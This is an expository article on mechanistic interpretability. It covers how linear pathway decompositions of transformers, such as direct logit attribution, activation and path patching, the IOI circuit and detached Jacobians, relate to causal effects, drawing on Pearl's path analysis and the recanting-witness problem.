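# Causal interpretation of linear pathway decompositions of neural networks

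## What are linear-looking pathways, and how does one intervene on them?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers (weights) set by training rather than by a programmer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe in understandable terms what those steps compute. One of its standard techniques is to rewrite the computation as a sum of pathways. A pathway is a route from the input, or from some part inside the network, through later parts to the output, with one weight or one matrix for each step. For a given input, each pathway has a number that gives its share of the output. People may interpret a large share causally, as meaning that the network gave its answer because of that pathway.

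But neural networks are not linear, so an analyst has to rework the computation before it looks like a sum of this kind. Whether the causal reading holds depends on how the analyst did this, and on whether changing the pathway and rerunning the network gives the result expected from the number. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

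A transformer language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's parts in the order they run. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

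Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Before each block, layer normalization brings the vector to a standard scale. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A component is any part whose output one can isolate, from a whole MLP layer down to one neuron.

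Since the layers only ever add to the stream, its final state is the embedding $x_0$ plus the outputs $c_k$ of all the components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this fact. If $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, and one leaves normalization aside for a moment,

$$\text{logit}_t = w_t\cdot x_0+\sum_k w_t\cdot c_k .$$

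Each term measures how far one component's output points in the direction that raises the logit of $t$. This is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents it as an extension of the logit lens, an older technique that applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an intermediate layer. Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later components. Researchers often study the difference between two logits, such as those for a right and a wrong answer, by replacing $w_t$ with $w_t-w_{t'}$.

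Layer normalization complicates the sum. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned rescaling and offset. One can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division has to stay because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, so each term in the sum carries a factor $1/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ computed from that run. This common factor doesn't affect how components rank on a single run, but removing a component changes $\sigma$ and therefore the contribution of every other component.

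### From one attention head to a sum over paths

Elhage and colleagues split the work of an attention head into two parts. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The output of the head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{T}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The QK matrix (query and key) determines where the head looks: it scores each earlier position $j$ against the present position $i$, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The OV matrix (output and value) determines what the head moves from there into the stream at $i$. The formula is nonlinear in $x$ only because the attention pattern $A$ itself depends on $x$. So Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice, collecting the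 attention patterns on the first run and forcing them to the same values on the second. On the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

The rest is multiplication. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and with frozen patterns, each layer has the form "identity plus heads", and the product $(1+b)(1+a)$ expands to $1+a+b+ba$. Written out, with $x_j$ now standing for the embeddings, this is

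$$\text{logits}_i=W_U\Big[x_i+\sum_{h_1,j}A^{h_1}_{ij}W^{h_1}_{OV}x_j+\sum_{h_2,j}A^{h_2}_{ij}W^{h_2}_{OV}x_j+\sum_{h_1,h_2,j}(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{ij}W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}x_j\Big].$$

The term $W_Ux_i$ is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. Each term in the single sums is a path through one head. The double sum contains what Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads, in which a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. An attention-only model with 12 such layers would have $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, which is too many to inspect one by one.

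Elhage and colleagues measured how much the virtual heads matter in one small trained model. They saved the attention patterns and forced them on every later run. In each of these runs, they replaced every head's output with the one recorded on the previous run, using zeros the first time. Each further run therefore added paths through one more head, and the drop in prediction error showed how much those longer paths contributed. Paths through two heads reduced the error only a little, though the team warned that larger models may differ.

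One kind of influence has no term in the expansion at all. A first-layer head can alter the queries or the keys of a second-layer head (Q-composition and K-composition), and so change where that head attends. Induction heads depend on this. When a text has contained the tokens A B and A comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. It can find B because a "previous token head" in the layer below has copied information about A to B's position, where it enters the induction head's keys. Freeze the attention patterns and this service disappears from the sum, although the induction head could not do its job without it. (Elhage and colleagues first reported K-composition with a single first-layer head as the only composition in their model. They later traced that diagram to a software bug, and the corrected version shows more composition, including a second head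 on which two of the induction heads rely.)

### Where the linearity comes from

Some of the linearity comes from the architecture. Addition in the residual stream, the OV matrices and the unembedding are linear on every input, regardless of the analyst's choices. However, a sum over component outputs takes each output as given and doesn't explain how the component computed it.

Freezing nonlinearities lets an analyst trace linear pathways further back towards the input. The analyst runs the model on one prompt, records the quantities that make it nonlinear, usually attention patterns and normalization denominators, and treats them as constants. MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are harder to treat this way. Elhage and colleagues held that one cannot linearize through them as one does through attention. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) nonetheless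 freeze them in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They treat a neuron's activation on the run as a fixed weight on the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, then divide the neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to what each supplied to its input. These constants are correct for the recorded prompt, but the real quantities would generally take other values on another prompt or after an intervention.

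Gradients give linearity by approximation. For a small change $\Delta$ in some activation $x$,

$$f(x+\Delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta ,$$

and the right-hand side is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Removing a component is rarely a small change. Elhage and colleagues point to a case where the approximation should mislead: if an induction head attends to one position with near certainty, its softmax is saturated, a slight change to the key hardly moves the pattern, and the token that made the match possible gets almost no credit.

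A more drastic approach is to replace parts of the model with trained substitutes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which learn to imitate them using a small number of active features. They also freeze attention and normalization, so that the direct interactions between features become linear. This linearity is a property of the substitute model, so it doesn't establish that the original model works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues treat that as a separate claim that needs testing.

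### Contributions, causal effects and interventions

A contribution is the share of an output that a decomposition assigns to a component or pathway in the original run. A causal effect is the change in the output when one sets the component or pathway to another value and reruns the model. If $y(c)$ is the output with a component at its actual value $c$, the effect of changing it to $c'$ is $y(c')-y(c)$. Unlike a contribution, a causal effect depends on the choice of the replacement value $c'$ and of the background, meaning the state of everything outside the pathway during the change. Different interventions make these choices differently.

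Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with an uninformative value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for models that score text by human preference, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the model into internal states unlike those that real inputs produce.

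Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing, for example, one MLP layer's output with the saved output, and checks how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds components that deal with the landmark but doesn't detect what the prompts have in common, such as the expectation that a place name comes next.

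What patching shows depends on its direction. Noising inserts activations from the altered prompt into the original run, and shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts activations from the original prompt into the altered run, and shows which components are sufficient to restore it. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that responds only if both A and B are in their original state. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still altered. If C needs only one of A and B, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, and denoising A alone restores it.

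Path patching replaces a component's value only along chosen connections. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the component, so it cannot distinguish between two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the first, A affects the output through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and merely amplifies or dampens the signal. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second arrangement.

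### Indirect object identification

The standard example of a claim about pathways comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to take the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

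Their main measure is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For comparison, they built "ABC" sentences from the same templates, using three unrelated names so that no name repeats. These sentences supplied the averages for mean ablation and the replacement values for path patching. They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for the heads that directly affect the output, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit, a set of components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour, has 26 heads in seven roles.

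| Role | Heads (layer.head) | Function in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
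| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

The main route thus runs from the duplicate token and induction heads, through the values of the S-inhibition heads, into the queries of the name movers, and from there to the logits. Wang and colleagues tested parts of it by intervention. When they replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from sentences in which "Mary" is the repeated name, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by about as much as it had been lower before. When they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the original logit difference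 remained. These interventions left the MLP layers in place. The model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a known circuit to compare with. IOI results depend on the prompts and the scoring. The paper reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3% by counting an answer as correct whenever the model scores the correct name above the other name.

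The IOI circuit is an awkward test case for linear pathways because its central step goes through queries. The S-inhibition heads change an attention pattern, and an expansion with frozen patterns has no term for that change. Chen and colleagues handle this with a convention of dividing each head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values and tracing all three back. On 100 IOI prompts, with no intervention, this procedure recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of first among attention heads above layer 0 as sources of the name movers' queries, and they appeared as sources in every tracing.

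Components in layer 0 also received high credit, and they kept it when Chen and colleagues switched to ABC prompts, where there is no repeated name to detect. Components of the established circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on ABC prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 components act like a bias term, making a constant contribution whatever the prompt. Measuring their large contribution on IOI prompts alone would not have distinguished them from the heads that detect the repeated name.

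## When does a pathway's weight equal its causal effect?

In a linear system, a pathway's weight equals its causal effect. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis, the arithmetic of such systems, in the early twentieth century. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, credit him with the first use of causal graphs. Neural networks aren't linear, but the linear case shows what we assume when we interpret a weight causally.

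### Linear path analysis

In a linear structural model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a term $u$ for everything the model leaves out. Each weight, called a path coefficient, labels the arrow from a cause to its effect. The equations describe what happens under intervention. If someone forces a variable to a value, that variable's equation no longer applies, but the others still hold.

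Suppose that $x$ affects $m$ with coefficient 2, $m$ affects $y$ with coefficient 3, and $x$ also affects $y$ directly with coefficient −1. Then

$$m=2x+u_m,\qquad y=3m-x+u_y,$$

and substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$y=(3\cdot 2)\,x-x+3u_m+u_y=5x+3u_m+u_y .$$

The path through $m$ contributes 6 and the direct path contributes −1, for a total effect of 5. Raising $x$ by one unit raises $y$ by five, whatever the starting value of $x$ and the values of the $u$ terms.

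The same holds for any number of variables. Put them in a vector $v$ and the coefficients in a matrix $B$, where $B_{ij}$ is the coefficient on the arrow from $j$ to $i$. Then $v=Bv+u$, and therefore

$$v=(I-B)^{-1}u=(I+B+B^2+\dots)\,u .$$

An entry of $B^2$ is $\sum_k B_{ik}B_{kj}$, the sum of the products of coefficients along all two-step paths from $j$ to $i$. $B^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The series ends because no arrow leads back to an earlier variable. The total effect of one variable on another is thus the sum of the effects along all paths between them, each of which is the product of the path's coefficients. Elhage and colleagues' expansion of a transformer with frozen attention patterns has the same form.

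Even here, the weight of one path can differ in sign from the total effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. In the worked example, direct logit attribution would include the −1 but not the 6.

Even in a linear system, the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. If $x=4$ on some run, the direct path contributes −4 to $y$. Replacing $x$ with zero along that path alone raises $y$ by 4, but replacing it with an average value of 3 raises $y$ by only 1. In general, replacing $x$ with $x'$ along a path of weight $w$ changes the output by $w(x'-x)$. Zero ablation and mean ablation can therefore give different effects for the same pathway even when the weight is correct.

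### Three conditions for the causal reading

The linear result holds only if the weights stay fixed under the intervention. If the coefficient from $m$ to $y$ in the example is $1+2x$ instead of 3, it still equals 3 at $x=1$, so a decomposition of that run again gives contributions of 6 and −1 (leaving out the $u$ terms). From these contributions, we would predict that raising $x$ to 2 raises $y$ by 5, but $y$ rises by 13, from 5 to $5\cdot4-2=18$. Attention weights also depend on the input.

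The result also requires additivity, meaning that changing two pathways together has the sum of their separate effects. In addition, each pathway's effect must not depend on the background. These two requirements are equivalent for two pathways that meet only at the output. The distinction still matters because the background includes more than the other pathways an analyst has listed. In a transformer, it also includes the rest of the prompt and the normalization denominator.

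Pearl illustrates dependence on the background with a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, because the drug causes headaches. The drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The controlled direct effect of the drug is its effect when aspirin is held at a level the experimenter chooses, and with aspirin present the drug works. The natural direct effect is its effect when aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, so the drug does nothing. In a linear system, both effects would equal the path coefficient.

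Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Then the indirect effect, which Pearl defines by withholding the drug and giving the aspirin that the patient would have taken with it, is also zero. Both effects are zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change always equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. Here the reverse change takes the drug away while the aspirin continues. This loses the cure, so its direct effect is $-1$ and the total effect is $0-(-1)=1$. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the formula becomes the ordinary sum of direct and indirect effects. Noising and denoising can likewise give different results for the same component because they change it while the rest of the network is in different states.

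### Path-specific effects

In a nonlinear system one can still ask what a change does along one path, but the answer no longer comes from multiplying coefficients. Pearl defines it through an intervention. Let $x$ affect $z$, let both affect $w$, and let $z$ and $w$ affect $y$:

$$z=f_Z(x),\qquad w=f_W(z,x),\qquad y=f_Y(z,w).$$

Suppose that $x$ changes from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value, and that one wants its effect along $x\to z\to w\to y$ only. Holding $z$ or $w$ constant would block the path. Pearl instead fixes individual inputs to the functions. The function for $w$ receives the new $z$ but the old $x$, and the function for $y$ receives the new $w$ but the old $z$. With $z^*$ and $w^*$ for the values under $x^*$, the path-specific effect is

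$$f_Y\big(z^*,\,f_W(f_Z(x),\,x^*)\big)-f_Y(z^*,w^*).$$

Path patching carries out this operation on a neural network. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen place the operation in a hierarchy of interventions. A node intervention gives a variable one value for everything downstream, as ordinary activation patching does. An edge intervention gives it different values on different outgoing arrows. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, such a cigarette has the same effect on the heart as not smoking, but keeps the other effects of smoking. A path intervention sets the source separately for each complete path, so the variables in between may also need two values at once.

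Path-specific effects can add up to the total effect without any of them being the unique effect of its path. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) splits a total effect into four parts by switching four paths, one after another, from the treated to the untreated value. The parts add up in any system because each step begins where the previous one ended, but the size of each part can depend on the order of switching. For Pearl's patient, switching the direct path off first attributes the whole cure to that path, while switching the aspirin path off first attributes it all to aspirin.

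### The recanting witness

Path-specific effects are often impossible to measure in people, even with unlimited experiments. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains why, using an example in which the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Both pneumonia and antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Measuring this would require pneumonia to take two values at once in the same patient: its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

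Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it needs a different value on each route. It lies on a path under study and also has a route to the outcome that the study excludes. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers, but in this example headaches affect survival only through painkillers. One can therefore hold painkillers at their no-AZT level without needing two values for headache.

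Avin and colleagues construct two populations to prove that experiments cannot answer the question. Each has three equally common types of people, and the witness variable is whether a person has a condition. In the first population, one type has the condition only with treatment, and the other two have it only without treatment. In the second, one type always has the condition, one never has it, and one has it only without treatment. In both populations, two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people have the condition, and no experiment can tell the populations apart. Suppose the witness affects an outcome by two routes. The outcome occurs if either route carries the value "has the condition", and otherwise half the time by chance. If one route carries the witness's treated value and the other its untreated value, the probability that the outcome does not occur is 0 in the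 first population and 1/6 in the second.

Avin and colleagues note that linear models don't have this problem. If the outcome were the sum of the two routes, its average would depend only on the two rates, which experiments reveal. Without linearity or some other restriction, the problem remains, and *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) still has to exclude recanting witnesses to estimate effects from human data.

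The residual stream creates many recanting witnesses in a transformer. Suppose the studied path runs from the input through component A to a later component B and on to the logits. A's output is also available to every other block after A and to the unembedding at the final position, so a change in A can always affect the logits without passing through B. Only the last block to write to the stream has a single route to the logits. In GPT-2 small, 13 blocks follow an attention head in layer 5, and a route can include or skip each one. That gives $2^{13}=8{,}192$ routes from the head to the logits, even at a single token position and with each block counted as one component.

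### What an experimenter can do with a network

Human studies are limited because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, but a network can process the same prompt repeatedly with the same result, apart from small numerical differences. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen remark that assumptions about a unit's joint responses to conflicting treatments are generally untestable. They mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, and a neural network is a similar case.

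The additive stream creates the routes around a path, but it also makes them easy to separate. The experimenter runs the model on the original and altered prompts and saves A's output from each. The experimenter then runs the original prompt again, subtracting A's old output from what B reads and adding the new one, while every other component still reads the old one. Only the components on the path receive B's resulting output. Because A can have two values at once, the experimenter can compute the path-specific effect directly, without any statistical assumption.

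This makes the effect measurable, but the effect need not equal the pathway's weight. It still depends on the background, so the result for one pair of prompts need not hold for another. B also reads an unusual stream, with A's output from one prompt and everything else from another, and this combination may not arise on any real input.

### Three strengths of causal claim

The evidence needed to support a claim about a pathway depends on the kind of claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by Pearl's causal ladder, which has association at the bottom, interventions above it, and counterfactuals at the top. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The table applies the ladder to head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit.

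| Strength | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Head 9.6 makes a large contribution when the model prefers the correct name | Recordings of ordinary runs |
| Effect of an intervention | Replacing the head's output lowers the logit difference on average | Reruns with the replacement, on a stated set of prompts |
| Counterfactual or mechanism | On this prompt the model would have failed without the head; this head is how the model does the task | The result for that same run, with a specification of what stays fixed; for the mechanism, also tests that rule out alternatives |

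Joshi and colleagues place any statistic computed from ordinary forward passes, including feature attribution, on the bottom rung, even when the result is described in causal terms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a similar view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its input features. They hold that gradient-based scores are associational and become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

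This is a little too strict for pathway weights. A correlation in a medical survey may be due to a hidden common cause, whereas an analyst computes a pathway weight from the equations that produced the output. The weight therefore implies a definite prediction about an intervention, but the weight alone doesn't show whether that prediction is right. At $x=1$, the linear example and the version with the changing coefficient have identical decompositions, 6 and −1, but they respond differently when $x$ changes. Distinguishing them requires either an intervention or knowledge of how the coefficient behaves.

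In a truly linear model, the weights are enough to answer even counterfactual questions, the top rung of the causal ladder. Suppose someone observes $x=1$, $m=3$ and $y=7$ in the worked example and asks what $y$ would have been with $x=2$. The standard procedure is to infer the unobserved terms from the observation, which gives $u_m=1$ and $u_y=-1$, and then set $x$ to 2 and recompute with those terms held fixed. This gives $m=5$ and $y=12$. The new $y$ is the observed value of 7 plus the total effect of 5.

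According to Joshi and colleagues, standard activation patching performs only the second step, and most claims that interpretability researchers word as counterfactuals rest on interventional evidence. Arguably, the prompt and trained weights fix everything in a deterministic network, so there is nothing left to infer in the first step, and rerunning the same prompt with a patch does answer the counterfactual question about that run. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers, and they name coupling through the residual stream as a possible exception. Even where they coincide, patching a component doesn't establish that it is *the* mechanism. Patching head 9.6 can show that it affects the answer under the tested conditions, but other heads might do the same job, and the IOI circuit has backup name movers that do.

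Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of its method. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. In a typical one-rung case, the paper described an activation-patching result with verbs such as "encodes" or "performs" or with the phrase "the circuit".

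These figures depend heavily on how you read such phrases. Language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the share fell to 47.0%. They caution that the study measures wording and doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

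## Does reproducing the output exactly make a decomposition causal?

Many attribution methods approximate a network with a linear function that may not behave like the network. Arcadia Science (2025), a biology research company, contrasts these methods with linear descriptions that reproduce the output exactly for a given input. An exact decomposition accounts for the whole output, but its weights can still give wrong predictions about interventions, as simple arithmetic can show.

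### The detached Jacobian

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes a Jacobian for complete language models while treating some quantities as constants. This extends the freezing that Elhage and colleagues proposed for attention-only models. The result is called the detached Jacobian because the software library PyTorch uses "detach" for treating a quantity as a constant. Detaching a quantity changes the derivatives but not the output.

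The method relies on writing every nonlinear operation as $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Golden freezes $A(x)$ at its value on the prompt and lets only the $x$ that the matrix multiplies vary.

| Operation | Formula | Frozen part | Part that stays variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | $x/\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(x)}$ | The denominator | The numerator |
| Swish activation | $x\cdot\operatorname{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ | The sigmoid | The factor $x$ |
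| GELU activation | $\tfrac12x\,(1+\tanh(\dots))$ | The bracket | The factor $x$ |
| Attention | $\operatorname{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$ | The softmax, with its queries and keys | The values $V=W_Vx$ |

After this change, each step of the network multiplies by a fixed matrix or adds up earlier results. A chain of such steps amounts to multiplication by one large matrix $M$, and the Jacobian of the function $Mx$ is $M$. Multiplying the Jacobian by the actual input therefore returns the actual output:

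$$y^*=\sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\,x_i^* .$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, $J_i^{+}$ is the detached Jacobian for that token, and $y^*$ is the final vector, from which the model computes its logits. In Llama 3.2 3B, each Jacobian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. There is no remainder because many open-weight models use linear layers without a bias. A bias would add a constant to the output that doesn't come from multiplying the input.

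With 64-bit numbers, the relative error of the reconstruction is below $10^{-13}$, which is little more than rounding error. Golden shows this for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and in an appendix for several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing detached, gives a reconstruction far from the output.

The matrices also look interpretable. Golden splits each one into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, ordered by strength. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the strongest input directions are close to the embeddings of words like "bridge" and "Marin". The output directions correspond to candidate next words like "most" and "first". One pair often dominates. Stable rank, which equals 1 when a matrix has only one pair, averaged 1.06 for the first token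 of 100 short phrases in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

However, Golden states that the match holds only at the input used to compute the matrices, and that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so there is no obvious need to explore the space between them. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe one run. But a causal claim is about what would happen if something in the run changed, and replacing one token with another moves the input to a distant point, where a new set of matrices applies.

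Golden reports one kind of intervention, a pilot with three prompts. He computed the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the new prompt's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in sentences about Arizona and New York.

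He takes this as validation that the matrices capture actual semantic representations. It is weak evidence for interpreting their weights causally, because it doesn't test whether a weight predicts the effect of changing a token in the prompt it came from. The result may also have a simpler explanation. A matrix with a single dominant pair maps nearly every input to the same output direction. If the intermediate matrices are like this too, multiplying by them does much the same as adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector.

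### What a frozen factor predicts

The function $y=x\cdot x$ shows the difference between reconstructing an output and predicting how it changes. At $x=3$, freezing one of the two factors gives the linear form $y=3x$, which returns the correct output, 9. The ordinary gradient at that point is $2x=6$. Multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the correct output, so the gradient does not reconstruct the output. The table compares what the linear form and the gradient predict when $x$ changes.

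| Change in $x$ | Predicted by the frozen form | Predicted by the gradient | True change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 to 0 | −9 | −18 | −9 |

For small steps, the gradient is nearly right, while the frozen form misses half of the change because $x$ affects the output through both factors and one of them is frozen. At 4, both predictions are wrong, but the gradient's is much closer, even though the gradient does not reproduce the output.

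The frozen form does get the last row right. Its slope of 3 is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve, so it gives the correct effect of removing the whole input, but not of removing part of it. Suppose $x$ is the sum of two components, $a=1$ and $b=2$. The frozen form assigns 3 to $a$ and 6 to $b$. Removing $a$ leaves $2^2=4$, a loss of 5, and removing $b$ leaves 1, a loss of 8. The contributions add up to the output of 9, but neither equals the loss from removing that component.

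A frozen weight can even have the wrong sign. For the Swish function with $\beta=1$, an input of −2 gives $-2\times0.119=-0.238$. With the weight frozen at 0.119, raising the input from −2 to −1 would raise the output by 0.119. The actual output falls to −0.269, because Swish is still decreasing at −2 and reaches its minimum at about −1.28.

These errors disappear wherever $A(x)$ stays constant around the input. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers without biases is piecewise linear, so the same matrix applies throughout a region around the input. Within that region, the frozen weights equal the gradient and correctly predict the effect of any change. Golden instead describes transformers as "pointwise" linear because their matrices change from one input to the next.

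### Many decompositions are exact

Exact decompositions are also not unique. Let $y=g\cdot v$, with $g=2$ and $v=5$, so that $y=10$. If we freeze $g$, the output is $2v$ and all the credit goes to $v$. If we freeze $v$, the output is $5g$ and all the credit goes to $g$. We can also average the two, which gives 5 to each factor, or use any other split that adds up to 10. If we intervene instead, setting either factor to zero removes the entire output, while raising $g$ by one adds 5 and raising $v$ by one adds 2.

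This choice arises in Llama 3, whose SwiGLU layers multiply two branches, a gate and a value, that both read from the residual stream. Golden freezes the gate, so credit flows back through the value branch. One could instead freeze the value branch and the sigmoid inside the gate. The result would still be linear in the stream and reproduce the output exactly, but credit would flow back through the gate.

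In fact, an exact linear map exists for any function at all. Given a nonzero input $x^*$ and an output $y^*$, the matrix

$$\frac{y^*\,x^{*T}}{x^{*T}x^*}$$

turns $x^*$ into $y^*$ whatever process produced $y^*$. For a single token in Llama 3.2 3B, reproducing the output imposes 3,072 equations on a matrix with about 9.4 million entries. The detached Jacobian is more informative than this trivial matrix because it follows the operations that the model carried out. The evidence for it therefore lies in how one builds it, and the tiny reconstruction error mostly confirms that the software froze the right terms.

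The most consequential choice is whether to freeze the attention pattern. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits the ordinary Jacobian of an attention head into a value transport term and two gating terms. Value transport is the effect of changing the information that a token carries, while the gating terms capture the effects of changing the queries and keys. Freezing the attention pattern keeps only value transport.

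How much this leaves out depends on how much the values of the attended tokens differ. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens with values 4 and 0, so its output is 2. If a key changes and the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the output rises to 3.6, but a decomposition with a frozen attention pattern predicts no change. If both tokens had the value 4, the output would stay at 4 and the prediction would be right.

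Chen and colleagues show how far methods can disagree. Two of the methods they compare, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, on which relevance patching also builds. Both pass a score back from the output by rules that conserve it, so the credit always adds up to the score. AttnLRP passes credit through the attention softmax, while CP-LRP blocks that route, which amounts to freezing the attention pattern. Chen and colleagues applied both to GPT-2 small on 100 IOI prompts to estimate how much each token supports the repeated name over the correct one. The second occurrence of the repeated name received 2.1% of the positive credit under AttnLRP and 26.2% under CP-LRP.

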